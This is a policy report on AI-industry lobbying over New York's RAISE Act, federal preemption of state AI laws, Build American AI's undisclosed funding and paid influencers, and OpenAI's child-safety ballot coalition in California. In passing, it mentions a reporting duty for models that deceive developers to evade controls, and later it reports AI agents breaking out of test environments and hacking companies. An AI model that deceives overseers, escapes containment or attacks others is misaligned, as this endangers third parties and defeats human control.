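The AI Alliance is a nonprofit whose members include Meta, IBM, Intel, Oracle and Uber, along with universities in several countries. In June 2025 it wrote to New York legislators to express "deep concern" about the RAISE Act, which it called "unworkable". On 23 November, while the bill awaited Hochul's decision, it began running ads on Meta's platforms titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth". The ads said the bill would slow a technology sector that supported 400,000 jobs. Field (2025), in *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, used Meta's Ad Library to estimate that the campaign had cost between $17,000 and $25,000 in a month and might have reached more than two million people.

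The members Field lists include New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field asked the universities whether they knew they had "inadvertently" been part of an ad campaign against the bill. Only Northeastern replied, and it gave no comment before publication. There is no public evidence that any of them approved or objected to the ads.

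The universities' silence doesn't reveal much, since their press offices have little to gain from answering a question like that. Many of them plausibly knew nothing, because the Alliance also catalogues datasets and ranks priorities for AI safety research, and a university could have joined for that work without expecting to hear about state legislation. Universities had little direct stake in the RAISE Act, which exempted their academic research. Field notes that some of them have partnerships with AI companies or funding from them, but the examples involve OpenAI and Anthropic, which Field does not name as Alliance members.

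Meta's ad library named only the AI Alliance, not the members that had paid for or approved the ads. A New Yorker who looked up the Alliance would have found Cornell and NYU listed as members alongside Meta, which could suggest that academics had a larger role in the advertising decisions than they did.

### What New York's lobbying law reveals

State law made AIN's agreement with J Strategies available to reporters. A lobbyist who earns or spends more than $5,000 a year on lobbying must register, and the New York State Senate's *Statement of registration*, the statute as it stood in May 2026, requires the lobbyist to attach the written contract with the client. Anyone may inspect the registration. A contract can show what the client hired the lobbyist to do, which California's one-letter codes cannot.

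The law also applies after a bill passes. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* includes attempts to influence the governor's "approval or disapproval" of legislation in lobbying, so a campaign aimed at Hochul counts just as one aimed at the Assembly does.

New York's grassroots lobbying regulation, in the March 2024 text published by the legal website Justia, covers a message only if it concerns a particular state decision, takes a position on it and includes a call to action. The federal tax rules apply much the same test. Under the state regulation, an official's phone number or a ready-made petition counts as a call to action, even without a request to use it.

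AIN's Facebook ads with the form letter clearly meet that test, but the AI Alliance's ads may not. In the text that Field quotes, the AI Alliance attacks the bill and then writes "let's champion a future" in which AI is open and trustworthy, but it doesn't ask anyone to contact an official. Unless the ads linked to such a request, they may have fallen outside the lobbying law. Both groups were trying to stop or change the same bill, and the AI Alliance's ads ran closer to the decision.

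An organisation that expects to spend more than $5,000 a year on lobbying must report in July and January. It must itemise every expense above $75, with the recipient and the purpose. California's threshold for itemising is $2,500. People who only write, film or place an ad do not have to register as lobbyists, but the organisation's report should still show what it paid them.

New York also requires some groups to name their funders. Under New York State Senate's *Semi-annual reports* (2022), the duty applies to a group that hires or employs lobbyists if both of these are true:

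- it has spent more than $15,000 on lobbying in the year;
- lobbying in New York made up at least 3% of its total spending.

The group must then name every source that gave more than $2,500 towards the lobbying. Charities under section 501(c)(3) are exempt, and the state can exempt a 501(c)(4) in a field such as civil rights, where donors might face threats or reprisals. Under *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 19 § 943.9*, in force since January 2025, the "beneficial client", on whose behalf the lobbyist works, must report the sources even if someone else hired the lobbyist.

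New York also has an exception for membership dues, but it is narrower than California's. The group must name the member but need not give the amount, and Justia's *Contribution Reporting Requirements* tells filers to enter such a contribution as $0. If Andreessen Horowitz paid AIN entirely through dues, the report would show that the firm was a source but not what share of the money it supplied.

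AIN almost certainly met both thresholds. Its contracts alone were worth many times $15,000, and it would have had to spend more than $10 million in the year for $300,000 to be less than 3% of its spending. Unless it qualified for an exemption, it should have named its large funders. The AI Alliance's position is less clear. Its ads cost more than $15,000, but they count towards the threshold only if they were lobbying, and the Alliance would be exempt if a 501(c)(3) charity ran the campaign. Neither Transformer nor Field mentions a source-of-funding report from either group, so it is uncertain whether either filed one. The state publishes data from these filings in its online *Client Semi-Annual Report* dataset.

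A group names its funders only in its half-yearly reports. The one due in July 2025 covered only the first weeks of AIN's New York campaign, and the next, for July to December, was not due until 15 January 2026, four weeks after Hochul signed the bill. Lobbyists also file reports every two months, so the public could see some of the later spending before she decided.

### The case against the bill and the sponsors' reply

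AIN argued that the RAISE Act and the other bills defined critical harm and violations too vaguely, and that large penalties for unclear offences would discourage investment and could force start-ups to close. It also objected that the bills put the burden on developers acting in good faith instead of on people who misuse AI. The Chamber of Progress told Hochul that the RAISE Act had no clear policy rationale and was not urgent.

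The complaint about vagueness has some merit. Ranjit Singh of the think tank Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general interpreted "reasonable". Courts routinely apply that word in ordinary negligence cases, but they have hardly any precedents for the release of an AI model. A developer would have had to guess what the attorney general would later consider an unreasonable risk, with up to $10 million at stake.

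The argument about start-ups is weaker. The bill applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million on training, which excluded nearly every early-stage business. AIN warned in its memo that educators, domestic violence services and even students could face legal trouble. That may have been a fair worry about the other two bills, but the RAISE Act did not regulate any of those people. It could have hurt start-ups indirectly, by leading a large developer to withhold a model that they wanted to build on. When others misused a model, the bill attributed the harm to its developer only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable and the developer could reasonably have prevented it.

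Bores told Transformer that he had sent the affected companies an early draft about a year before, and a second one in December 2024. Some responded with "very substantive engagement". He said venture capital groups in California declined to propose specific edits and then spent money to kill the bill. He considered the law necessary because companies had not lived up to the spirit of safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, and because the pressure to raise money and meet quarterly targets encourages shortcuts. Gounardes compared the bill to requiring seat belts and airbags. Both sponsors would have preferred a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one soon.

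Supporters also ran an organised campaign. On 12 December more than 150 parents sent Hochul a letter asking her to sign the bill without changes. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which receives money from philanthropies, lists itself and ParentsTogether as the letter's organisers. Field's article on the AI Alliance mentions the letter but not who organised it. New York's definition of grassroots lobbying covers asking parents to write to the governor about a bill, as it covered AIN's form letter. Both the parents and the founders who opposed the bill may well have held their views already.

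Of 79 letters sent to legislators about the RAISE Act, 73 supported it, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Far more of the letters about California's SB 1047 had opposed it than supported it. Polling cited by Transformer found that 84% of New Yorkers backed the RAISE Act, although probably few of them knew its details.

### What Hochul changed

Hochul sent her redline to the sponsors on 9 December 2025. People who had seen it told Dayen that she had crossed out the whole bill and substituted a text close to California's SB 53. After ten days of negotiation she signed the bill as the Legislature had passed it, on the understanding that legislators would replace it in the new year. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the amendment won final passage on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March.

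| Provision | Passed in June and signed on 19 December 2025 | Hochul's redline | Amendment signed on 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of dangerous models | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban | No ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
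| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million for any violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline and part of the penalty for repeat violations. Field wrote that Hochul had lengthened the deadline, which was true of her redline but not of the final law. The original text was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the release ban appears to have been formally in effect for eight days.

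The amendment kept the deadline but changed what developers must report, which makes the deadline less important. In the version published by the New York State Senate, developers must report the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or injury. Gounardes had written the original provision to avoid that condition, which he regarded as a loophole in California's law, since stolen weights could help someone build a weapon long before anyone was hurt. The amended version still requires developers to report one kind of incident before anyone is hurt. They must report a model that deceives them to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

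The amendment also changed which companies bear the main duties, replacing the June bill's test of spending on training with a test of annual revenue above $500 million. Transformer had pointed out that the spending test could cover a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which may be training very large models without earning any revenue. Under the amendment, such a developer must still report serious incidents, but the clause on civil penalties covers only large developers. The start-ups helped by this change were those with enough money to train frontier models.

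In other respects the final law is stricter than California's. Large developers must register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, disclose their main owners and pay the office's costs. They also have less time to report most incidents than the 15 days California allows. The amendment also lowered the original bill's threshold for a catastrophe from at least 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50.

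### Why she changed it

In her signing memorandum, Hochul wrote that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Opponents had made the same complaint, but as with Newsom's vetoes, that is weak evidence that they persuaded her.

The ads alone probably did not decide the outcome. Those with known prices cost at most about $155,000, less than 2% of what Google gave two Californian associations in the summer of 2024. The San Francisco Public Press dates AIN's $100,000 of digital ads to the weeks before Hochul's decision, but Transformer had already reported that spending in October. The AI Alliance's cheaper campaign did run in those weeks.

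Ads can also influence a governor without persuading many voters. Hochul faced re-election in November 2026, and the ads showed her that some wealthy people cared about the bill. Gounardes said that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" while negotiating the amendment, and that venture capital firms and industry groups had published attacks on the bill in tandem. He was closely involved in the talks, but he had made concessions and so had a reason to emphasise the pressure. A super PAC had also started advertising against Bores's campaign for Congress shortly before Transformer reported that Hochul might weaken his bill.

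Direct lobbying probably mattered more than advertising. AIN committed about twice as much to lobbying contracts as to ads with known prices. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act. These companies could discuss particular clauses with the governor's staff, which they could not do through an ad about 400,000 jobs.

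Donors also had access to Hochul. Dayen reports that the investor Ron Conway, who was backing Leading the Future, and the trade association Tech:NYC held fundraisers for her in the weeks before the redline. A Tech:NYC representative had told *The New York Times* that the group wanted the bill to look more like California's law, which is what Hochul proposed. Supporters of the bill raised money for her too. In October, Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000 for her campaign while his bill awaited her signature. Some of Dayen's sources suspected that she had delayed her decision so she could collect from both sides, but they had no proof, and governors often leave contentious bills until December. The donations show that both sides valued her goodwill, and those who wanted a weaker bill got most of what they asked for.

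The effect of federal pressure is harder to assess. President Trump signed an order on 11 December directing agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Hochul had sent her redline two days earlier, so the order cannot explain her changes, although Trump had already announced that he intended to sign one. A law that matched California's might have been easier to defend, since both states could have used the same arguments. But the final version added requirements that California does not have, which is odd if Hochul was trying to avoid a fight over conflicting state rules.

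California's SB 53 best explains the wording of New York's law. The San Francisco Public Press found that the provisions New York adopted from SB 53 matched California's text by about 95%. Gounardes confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach and said, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that". SB 53 was a safe model for a governor who wanted to sign something, because another Democratic governor had signed it ten weeks earlier and large developers were already preparing to follow it. It would have been attractive even without any ads in New York. Some of the industry's influence may also have reached New York's law through SB 53, which lobbyists had helped to weaken before it passed.

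AIN did not get the veto it had asked for. In *AIN Statement on RAISE Act*, it thanked Hochul for amendments that recognised the needs of small technology companies, but complained that the law added to a patchwork of state rules. Gounardes said he was happy with the result and would try to restore the stricter reporting rule later.

Hochul has since taken a harder line. In September 2026, after several cases in which AI agents broke out of test environments and hacked other companies, she appeared with Bores and Gounardes to announce the new office's first full-time hire. She said the state could also investigate safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", Spangler reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney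 General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect.

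## Congress: ads for a federal law that overrides state AI laws

A developer that fails to stop a state AI law can still ask Congress to override it. This is called preemption, and a single federal law could displace California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and many other state laws. Companies have a reasonable argument for preemption, because they usually release the same model in every state and following one set of rules costs less than following fifty. But the federal law might require much less than the state laws it replaces, or nothing at all.

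### From a moratorium to a safety bill

In 2025, the budget package known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act initially included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. States that refused to comply would have risked losing federal broadband money, according to Issue One, which campaigned against the provision. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove it (Ropes & Gray, *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

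The Senate vote to remove the moratorium probably overstates the opposition to it, because a senator gains little by voting for a provision that is certain to fail. All 100 senators voted, and at least one of majority leader John Thune and Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz must have voted for removal. By September 2026, the two were drafting another bill to override state laws.

Supporters next tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes, but that failed too. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing agencies to challenge state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, or put financial pressure on the state. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according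 to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The 2026 bills offered more in return for preemption. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours.

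Thune and Cruz were negotiating their Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that the draft would also override state AI laws and that the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. The senators had published no text by mid-September. In *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) considered the bill the most likely route to action that year, but Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, had publicly raised concerns about it.

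By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws in any form. Democrats had won control of both chambers starting in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect state laws to keep varying after the election, though they think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets will have to be reintroduced.

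### What companies paid lobbyists

Eight large technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, while Congress was considering the moratorium. Meta spent $13.8 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $7.8 million, Microsoft $5.2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Minkin's analysis for Issue One, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*.

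Most of this spending probably had causes other than the fight over the moratorium, though Minkin presents it as part of that fight. In the same months of 2024, before the moratorium existed, Meta had spent only 1.5% less, Microsoft 2% less and Alphabet about 7% less. ByteDance, which spent $5.4 million of the total, was trying to keep TikTok in the United States. Nvidia's spending rose nearly fivefold to $1.6 million, but the company also lobbies about export controls on its chips.

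Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for work related to AI in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). The fourth-quarter total was a record $37.2 million, 38% more than a year earlier. During that quarter, Congress considered preemption in the defence bill and Trump signed his order.

Much of that money came from outside the AI industry. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) counted 1,448 lobbyists working on AI for software and services companies in 2025, about 30% of all AI lobbyists. The others represented industries such as health care, finance, media and defence. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). Some clients wanted protection from AI companies. Bloomberg Government found that the Recording Industry Association of America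 paid its lobbyists more than $1 million. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers, a songwriters' licensing body, paid registered lobbyists more than Anthropic did.

### The ads for and against preemption

The largest campaign for preemption with a clear link to AI investors came from Build American AI, the 501(c)(4) affiliated with the super PAC Leading the Future. Other groups campaigned mainly as allies of the president. Building America's Future, a conservative nonprofit, spent six figures on ads urging Congress to pass the single federal standard Trump wanted, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Pro-Trump Group Wades Into GOP Battle Over AI Regulation*. Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, announced a $100 million midterm campaign through the Innovation Council. MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting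 Trump's AI Agenda* describes Trump's AI agenda as including the effort to stifle state AI safety laws.

These are announced budgets, which are weaker evidence of spending than records of ads bought. A group has some reason to announce a large budget, since the announcement may worry legislators before any ads run.

Meta funded an earlier campaign through the American Edge Project. Between February and June 2024, the group spent $150,000 to $190,000 on more than 150 Facebook ads, according to Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads*. Some included the line "We need 100 letters TODAY". Their main arguments were that AI regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. The ads were probably not part of the campaign for preemption, because these arguments apply to regulation by any government and the ads ran a year before the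 Senate voted on the moratorium. Build American AI later used the argument about China heavily.

Opponents of preemption began with petitions. In 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that supports AI regulation, collected more than 25,000 signatures against the moratorium in two weeks. Common Sense Media announced its own signature total in *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate*. The two groups also signed a joint letter asking senators to remove the provision.

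In a Common Sense Media poll, more than four in five voters agreed that AI brings risks and that the country "shouldn't force states to sit on the sidelines for a full decade", wording that invites agreement. Nearly three-quarters wanted both the states and the federal government to set safeguards. That result is more useful, although it doesn't settle what should happen when state and federal rules conflict.

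Later ads focused on individual Democrats. While Trahan was working on her preemption bill, ARI ran ads in her Massachusetts district asking constituents to phone her and sign a petition, according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*. TelecomLive's *Backed by Anthropic, a Super PAC begins an ad blitz* reports that a super PAC backed by Anthropic ran an ad in northern New Jersey urging Josh Gottheimer, a co-chair of the House's new AI commission, to vote against a bill that would block state protections. This was probably an efficient use of money, because a preemption bill needs some Democratic support to look bipartisan and advertising in one district costs far less than a national campaign.

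### Who pays for Build American AI

In October 2025, as Build American AI prepared its first campaign, a person familiar with its plans said the new nonprofit would spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring. It would run issue ads about the AI industry's agenda in Congress and the states, while Leading the Future would work on elections, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

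The $10 million campaign began in November. It included television, digital and social media ads, and a plan to organise 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in one week. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy*, a republished CNBC report, attributes the campaign to Leading the Future and calls Build American AI its "advocacy arm".

It is unclear who paid for the $10 million campaign. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Leading the Future, a super PAC, had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025. Either most of the $10 million was still unspent, or other donors supplied it, or the super PAC paid some of the vendors directly. As a 501(c)(4), Build American AI does not have to disclose which of these happened.

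By August 2026 the group had about $50 million on hand, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*. The gift Transformer found is about 1% of that. Any further 2026 gifts from the super PAC Leading the Future would appear in its federal reports, but donors' direct gifts to the nonprofit would not. The nonprofit's 2026 tax return, which could arrive as late as November 2027, will not name the donors.

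The most likely donors to the nonprofit are the people and companies that fund the super PAC, Leading the Future. The Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), filed with the FEC against two related super PACs, lists Leading the Future's donors as the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, their firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna and the AI company Perplexity. This is an inference, though, because a company that wanted to avoid a public link with the super PAC would have a particular reason to give to the nonprofit.

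By the tests in the first section, Build American AI has little independence from the super PAC Leading the Future. The super PAC's staff launched the group and spoke for it, and the two take the same position on federal law. Without the donors' names, it is impossible to judge whether Build American AI is independent of any single donor.

### Its purpose and its 500,000 supporters

Nathan Leamer, the group's executive director, said it gave people enthusiastic about AI a way to contact their representatives in Washington. He thought there was broad public demand for a uniform national approach. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run Leading the Future, told Axios that the new group would highlight the opportunities AI offers workers and communities and challenge misinformation from "ideological groups".

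Build American AI has collected contact details from more than 500,000 people, whom it calls grassroots advocates. Leading the Future's leaders later said the number was close to 1 million. Transformer found in Google and Meta data that ads seeking sign-ups had cost $500,000 to $600,000 by the start of March 2026, and that people had seen them 10 to 12 million times. If nearly all of the first 500,000 people signed up through those ads, each sign-up cost a little over a dollar.

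Nearly every advocacy group advertises for members, and supporters found this way can be genuine. Transformer thought the list included plenty of real people. It is harder to tell what they agreed to. The ads asked people to help the American AI industry "beat China" and keep jobs at home. One read "Congress must act now", which a supporter of strict regulation could also endorse. Other ads were against "state-by-state AI rules", which described the group's aim more accurately. By contrast, people who signed ARI's petition had at least taken a position on preemption.

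The group also asked for a national standard without saying what should be in it. Transformer found no concrete proposal from Build American AI or its affiliates, and the website's template letter to legislators asked them to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Such a broad request could describe both the 2025 moratorium and a Senate bill that would let the government block a model's release, which developers would view very differently.

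Brad Carson dismissed the list as "vaporware", but he is not a neutral judge. He is ARI's president and also co-leads Public First Action, a rival group whose only disclosed donor was Anthropic. Transformer compares Build American AI with Stand With Crypto, a 501(c)(4) created by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Stand With Crypto graded candidates, formed local chapters and took supporters to the Capitol. Few of its members became effective organisers, in Transformer's view, but the group could point to ordinary voters who wanted what Coinbase wanted. Politicians found those voters harder to dismiss than donors, so even an inactive list can be worth a dollar a name.

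The campaign had no obvious early success in Congress, which left preemption out of the defence bill soon after the ads began. The ads did not persuade Trump either, since he had demanded "one Federal Standard" on social media six days before the launch. Leamer posted a photograph of himself at the White House on the day of Trump's message and said he was there to discuss a national framework. The meeting might have mattered more than the ads, but Trump's aides already favoured preemption.

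### Influencers and data centres

In 2026 Build American AI also paid social media influencers. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* summarises an investigation by WIRED magazine that described two phases. Lifestyle influencers first praised American AI in posts about family routines or personal productivity. Marketing agencies then offered creators thousands of dollars per video to talk about the risks of Chinese AI to jobs, privacy and national security. The agencies' suggested scripts had creators make these points while cooking or looking after children.

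Some creators accepted, but others refused because they disliked the focus on China or did not want to turn lifestyle videos into political messages. Some posts were labeled as ads, but viewers could not always tell who had paid for them.

China does compete with the United States in AI, and an influencer may sincerely worry about that. But a viewer who hears this worry from a parent making dinner will probably take it as a personal opinion, and judge it differently than if the same words were in an industry group's ad.

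In August 2026 the group turned to data centres, which had become a prominent issue in the midterms. It planned to spend millions of dollars on ads, research, press coverage and local organising, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. It said the campaign would expand as state legislatures prepared bills for 2027. It also announced a super PAC, Building the Future, to support and oppose state and federal candidates, but said it was concentrating on issues for now.

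Build American AI, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, said new data centres and energy infrastructure "must benefit communities first" and cited Colorado, Georgia and Texas as examples to follow. Georgia gives data centres tax exemptions, while Texas requires companies to pay their own infrastructure costs, a policy the group endorsed. Supporting some state rules for data centres is compatible with wanting to override state AI laws, because a data centre uses a particular state's land and power, while AI models are used across state lines. Paying for infrastructure is also a modest concession for a developer that badly needs the electricity.

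### The Lobbying Disclosure Act, step by step

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 is the main source of public information about federal lobbying, but it does not cover most of Build American AI's known activity.

A group that employs a lobbyist must register under the Act within 45 days if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. The Act defines a lobbyist as someone who makes more than one lobbying contact for a client or employer and, over three months, spends at least 20% of their working time for that client or employer on lobbying. If the group hires an outside firm that earns more than $3,500 in a quarter from the work, the firm registers and names the group as its client.

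A lobbying contact means calling, meeting, emailing or writing to a member of Congress, a congressional aide or a senior executive official about federal legislation or policy. The preparation and research behind the contact also count as lobbying. Speeches, articles and material that a group distributes to the public do not count as contacts.

cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant* explains that quarterly lobbying reports name the lobbyists, the topics and the amount of money. The official form, *Lobbying Report*, has one line for a lobbying firm's income and another for an organisation's own expenses.

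Many trade associations and some 501(c)(4)s may choose to use the tax code's definitions of lobbying in their quarterly reports. These definitions include both grassroots lobbying and lobbying of state legislatures, and the form gives only a single total. ProPublica, which publishes a searchable version of the reports, warns that some filers include state lobbying that does not belong there.

A filer must name affiliated organisations that help both to pay for and to direct its lobbying, but this rule does not cover individual donors. If Andreessen Horowitz paid for lobbying and helped direct it, the filer's report might have to name the firm, but a personal gift from Marc Andreessen could stay private.

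The table applies these rules to Build American AI.

| Activity | Standard federal definition | Tax-law option |
|---|---|---|
| Leamer's White House discussion of a national framework | Counts if he met a senior official | Counts if he met a senior official |
| Ads for a federal standard | Do not count | Count if they try to influence legislation |
| Constituents' calls to Congress | Do not count | The cost of organising them counts |
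| Influencers' videos about Chinese AI | Do not count | Probably do not count unless they concern legislation |
| Data-centre ads in Ohio | Do not count | Count if they try to influence state legislation |

Axios, CNBC and Transformer describe the group's campaigns without mentioning a lobbying registration, so it is unclear whether the group has one. Its public activity does not prove that it needed one, because it could have spent its entire $10 million on ads and calls without having to register. Leamer's White House visit may have been a lobbying contact, but a single contact does not make him a lobbyist, and he might spend less than a fifth of his time on lobbying.

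Registration would not necessarily reveal much either. Under the standard definition, the group might report $50,000 for a lobbyist's salary and expenses and leave out the $10 million. It would probably have to name Leading the Future as an affiliate if the super PAC helped pay for the lobbying, but that connection is already public. The tax-law option would produce a more realistic total but still would not reveal donors' names.

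### Why an ad label may not name the funder

Build American AI's influencers fall outside two federal agencies' rules on paid messages. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, requires influencers to disclose payment for commercial posts but exempts political messages. The FEC regulates election messages but has never acted on several proposed social media rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a republished *New York Times* investigation.

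In a commercial post, the word "ad" is usually enough to identify the sponsor, because viewers can guess that a shampoo company paid for a post promoting its shampoo. A video praising American AI features no such product, so viewers can't tell from the label whether OpenAI, Nvidia, a trade association or a nonprofit paid for it. An influencer might add the label out of habit or because an agency asked, and could still leave out the sponsor's name without breaking any federal rule.

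New FEC rules for influencers might not cover videos that Build American AI pays for. The commission's "paid for by" requirements apply mainly to political committees and to messages about candidates. Build American AI is a nonprofit, and a video about Chinese AI doesn't have to mention a candidate. Four states require influencers to disclose paid political messages, but only in state and local races.

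Platforms can also discourage clear labels. TikTok bans paid political content, including posts that creators are paid to make. Sander Jennings, an influencer who received $22,000 from Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California, said they had agreed to disclose the payment in the comments because TikTok removes paid political posts. The disclosures ended up in a hidden section for potentially offensive comments. Porter said the campaign had complied with the law.

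Secret sponsorship is common well beyond the AI industry. A marketing agency offered Michigan TikToker Kendall Boyle money to make videos about rising living costs. When she asked who was paying, she learned that it was Majority Forward, a nonprofit linked to a Democratic super PAC. The agency told her by email that disclosure was "not required" and that her posts would not mention the group. Majority Forward said it had fully followed FEC rules.

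Super PACs must report their spending, so their payments are easier to trace. Freedom PA, which supported a candidate in a Pennsylvania primary, disclosed payments to nearly 50 influencers for "social media consulting". Build American AI does not have to itemise its spending on issue campaigns. Its tax return will list only its best-paid contractors, which could include a marketing agency but probably not a creator who earned a few thousand dollars. Representative Mark Takano's proposed disclosure rule would cover people paid by candidates and political committees, so it would leave out influencers whom a 501(c)(4) pays to discuss AI.

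## OpenAI's funding of a child-safety coalition in California

In January 2026, OpenAI publicly backed a California ballot measure to protect children who use chatbots. By April, people at child-safety organisations were complaining that they had dealt with a coalition without knowing that OpenAI paid for it. Unlike Build American AI, which does not name its donors, OpenAI had put its name to a press release, but some of the groups whose support the coalition wanted still did not know about OpenAI's role.

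### How two ballot measures became one

Common Sense Media co-sponsored AB 1064, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Californians can also pass laws by voting on measures that reach the ballot through a petition. The group's founder, Jim Steyer, filed a measure in November, and OpenAI, whose lobbyists had opposed AB 1064, filed a competing one.

A company can block a popular, strict ballot measure in California by winning more votes for a milder one, because if voters approve two measures that conflict, the one with more votes prevails. Voters who can't tell the two apart may also reject both. Zukas (2026), in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, writes that OpenAI filed its measure to defeat the stronger one. That is a guess about motive, but the filing gave OpenAI something to bargain with either way.

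Common Sense Media also had some leverage. Its polling showed overwhelming support for stronger protections among voters of all parties, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI was facing several lawsuits, including four that blamed ChatGPT for a suicide, and would have found it uncomfortable to campaign against a children's charity.

On 9 January 2026 the two sides dropped their separate measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new text and welcomed OpenAI's "full support". Steyer said he did not want to confuse voters with competing measures. Companies often campaign through groups that the public trusts more, but their executives seldom say plainly why. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, did so when he told KQED that the partnership appealed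 to the company because Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents.

OpenAI pledged $10 million to the effort, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month. The company spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, according to Wilkins in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The pledge was more than three times that amount and more than 60 times what OpenAI reported spending on lobbying in California. In *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily*, however, Gizmodo could not establish how much of the money had reached the campaign.

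The $10 million was a modest sum for a statewide vote. The measure would have amended the state constitution, which requires about 875,000 valid signatures, so the money came to a little over $11 per signature. It might have paid to qualify the measure for the ballot, with little left for television advertising.

### What the measure required and what its critics wanted

The measure covered chatbots such as ChatGPT and other systems that simulate conversation. Companies would have had to estimate or check users' ages, known as age assurance, and give everyone under 18 protective settings. The measure would have banned advertising aimed at children, and banned selling their data without a parent's consent. It would also have barred chatbots from simulating romance with a child, encouraging emotional dependence or posing as human. Parents would have had controls over their children's use and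 alerts if a child showed signs of self-harm.

Companies would also have had to assess their own risks every year and undergo independent audits, with the results going to the state attorney general. The audits were a gain for Common Sense Media, which had dropped its support for SB 243 partly because the bill no longer required them.

Common Sense Media's main concession was on enforcement. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* reports that the group's original measure included a private right of action, letting people sue a company for breaking the new rules. Under the merged measure, the attorney general would have investigated violations and sought financial penalties.

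That change mattered a good deal to a company with millions of young users. An attorney general has a limited staff and chooses a few cases, often settling them, while thousands of families can each sue. A private right of action also simplifies a family's case by letting them point to a specific duty the company broke. Without one, the family has to persuade a court that older law, such as negligence or product liability, covers what a chatbot wrote.

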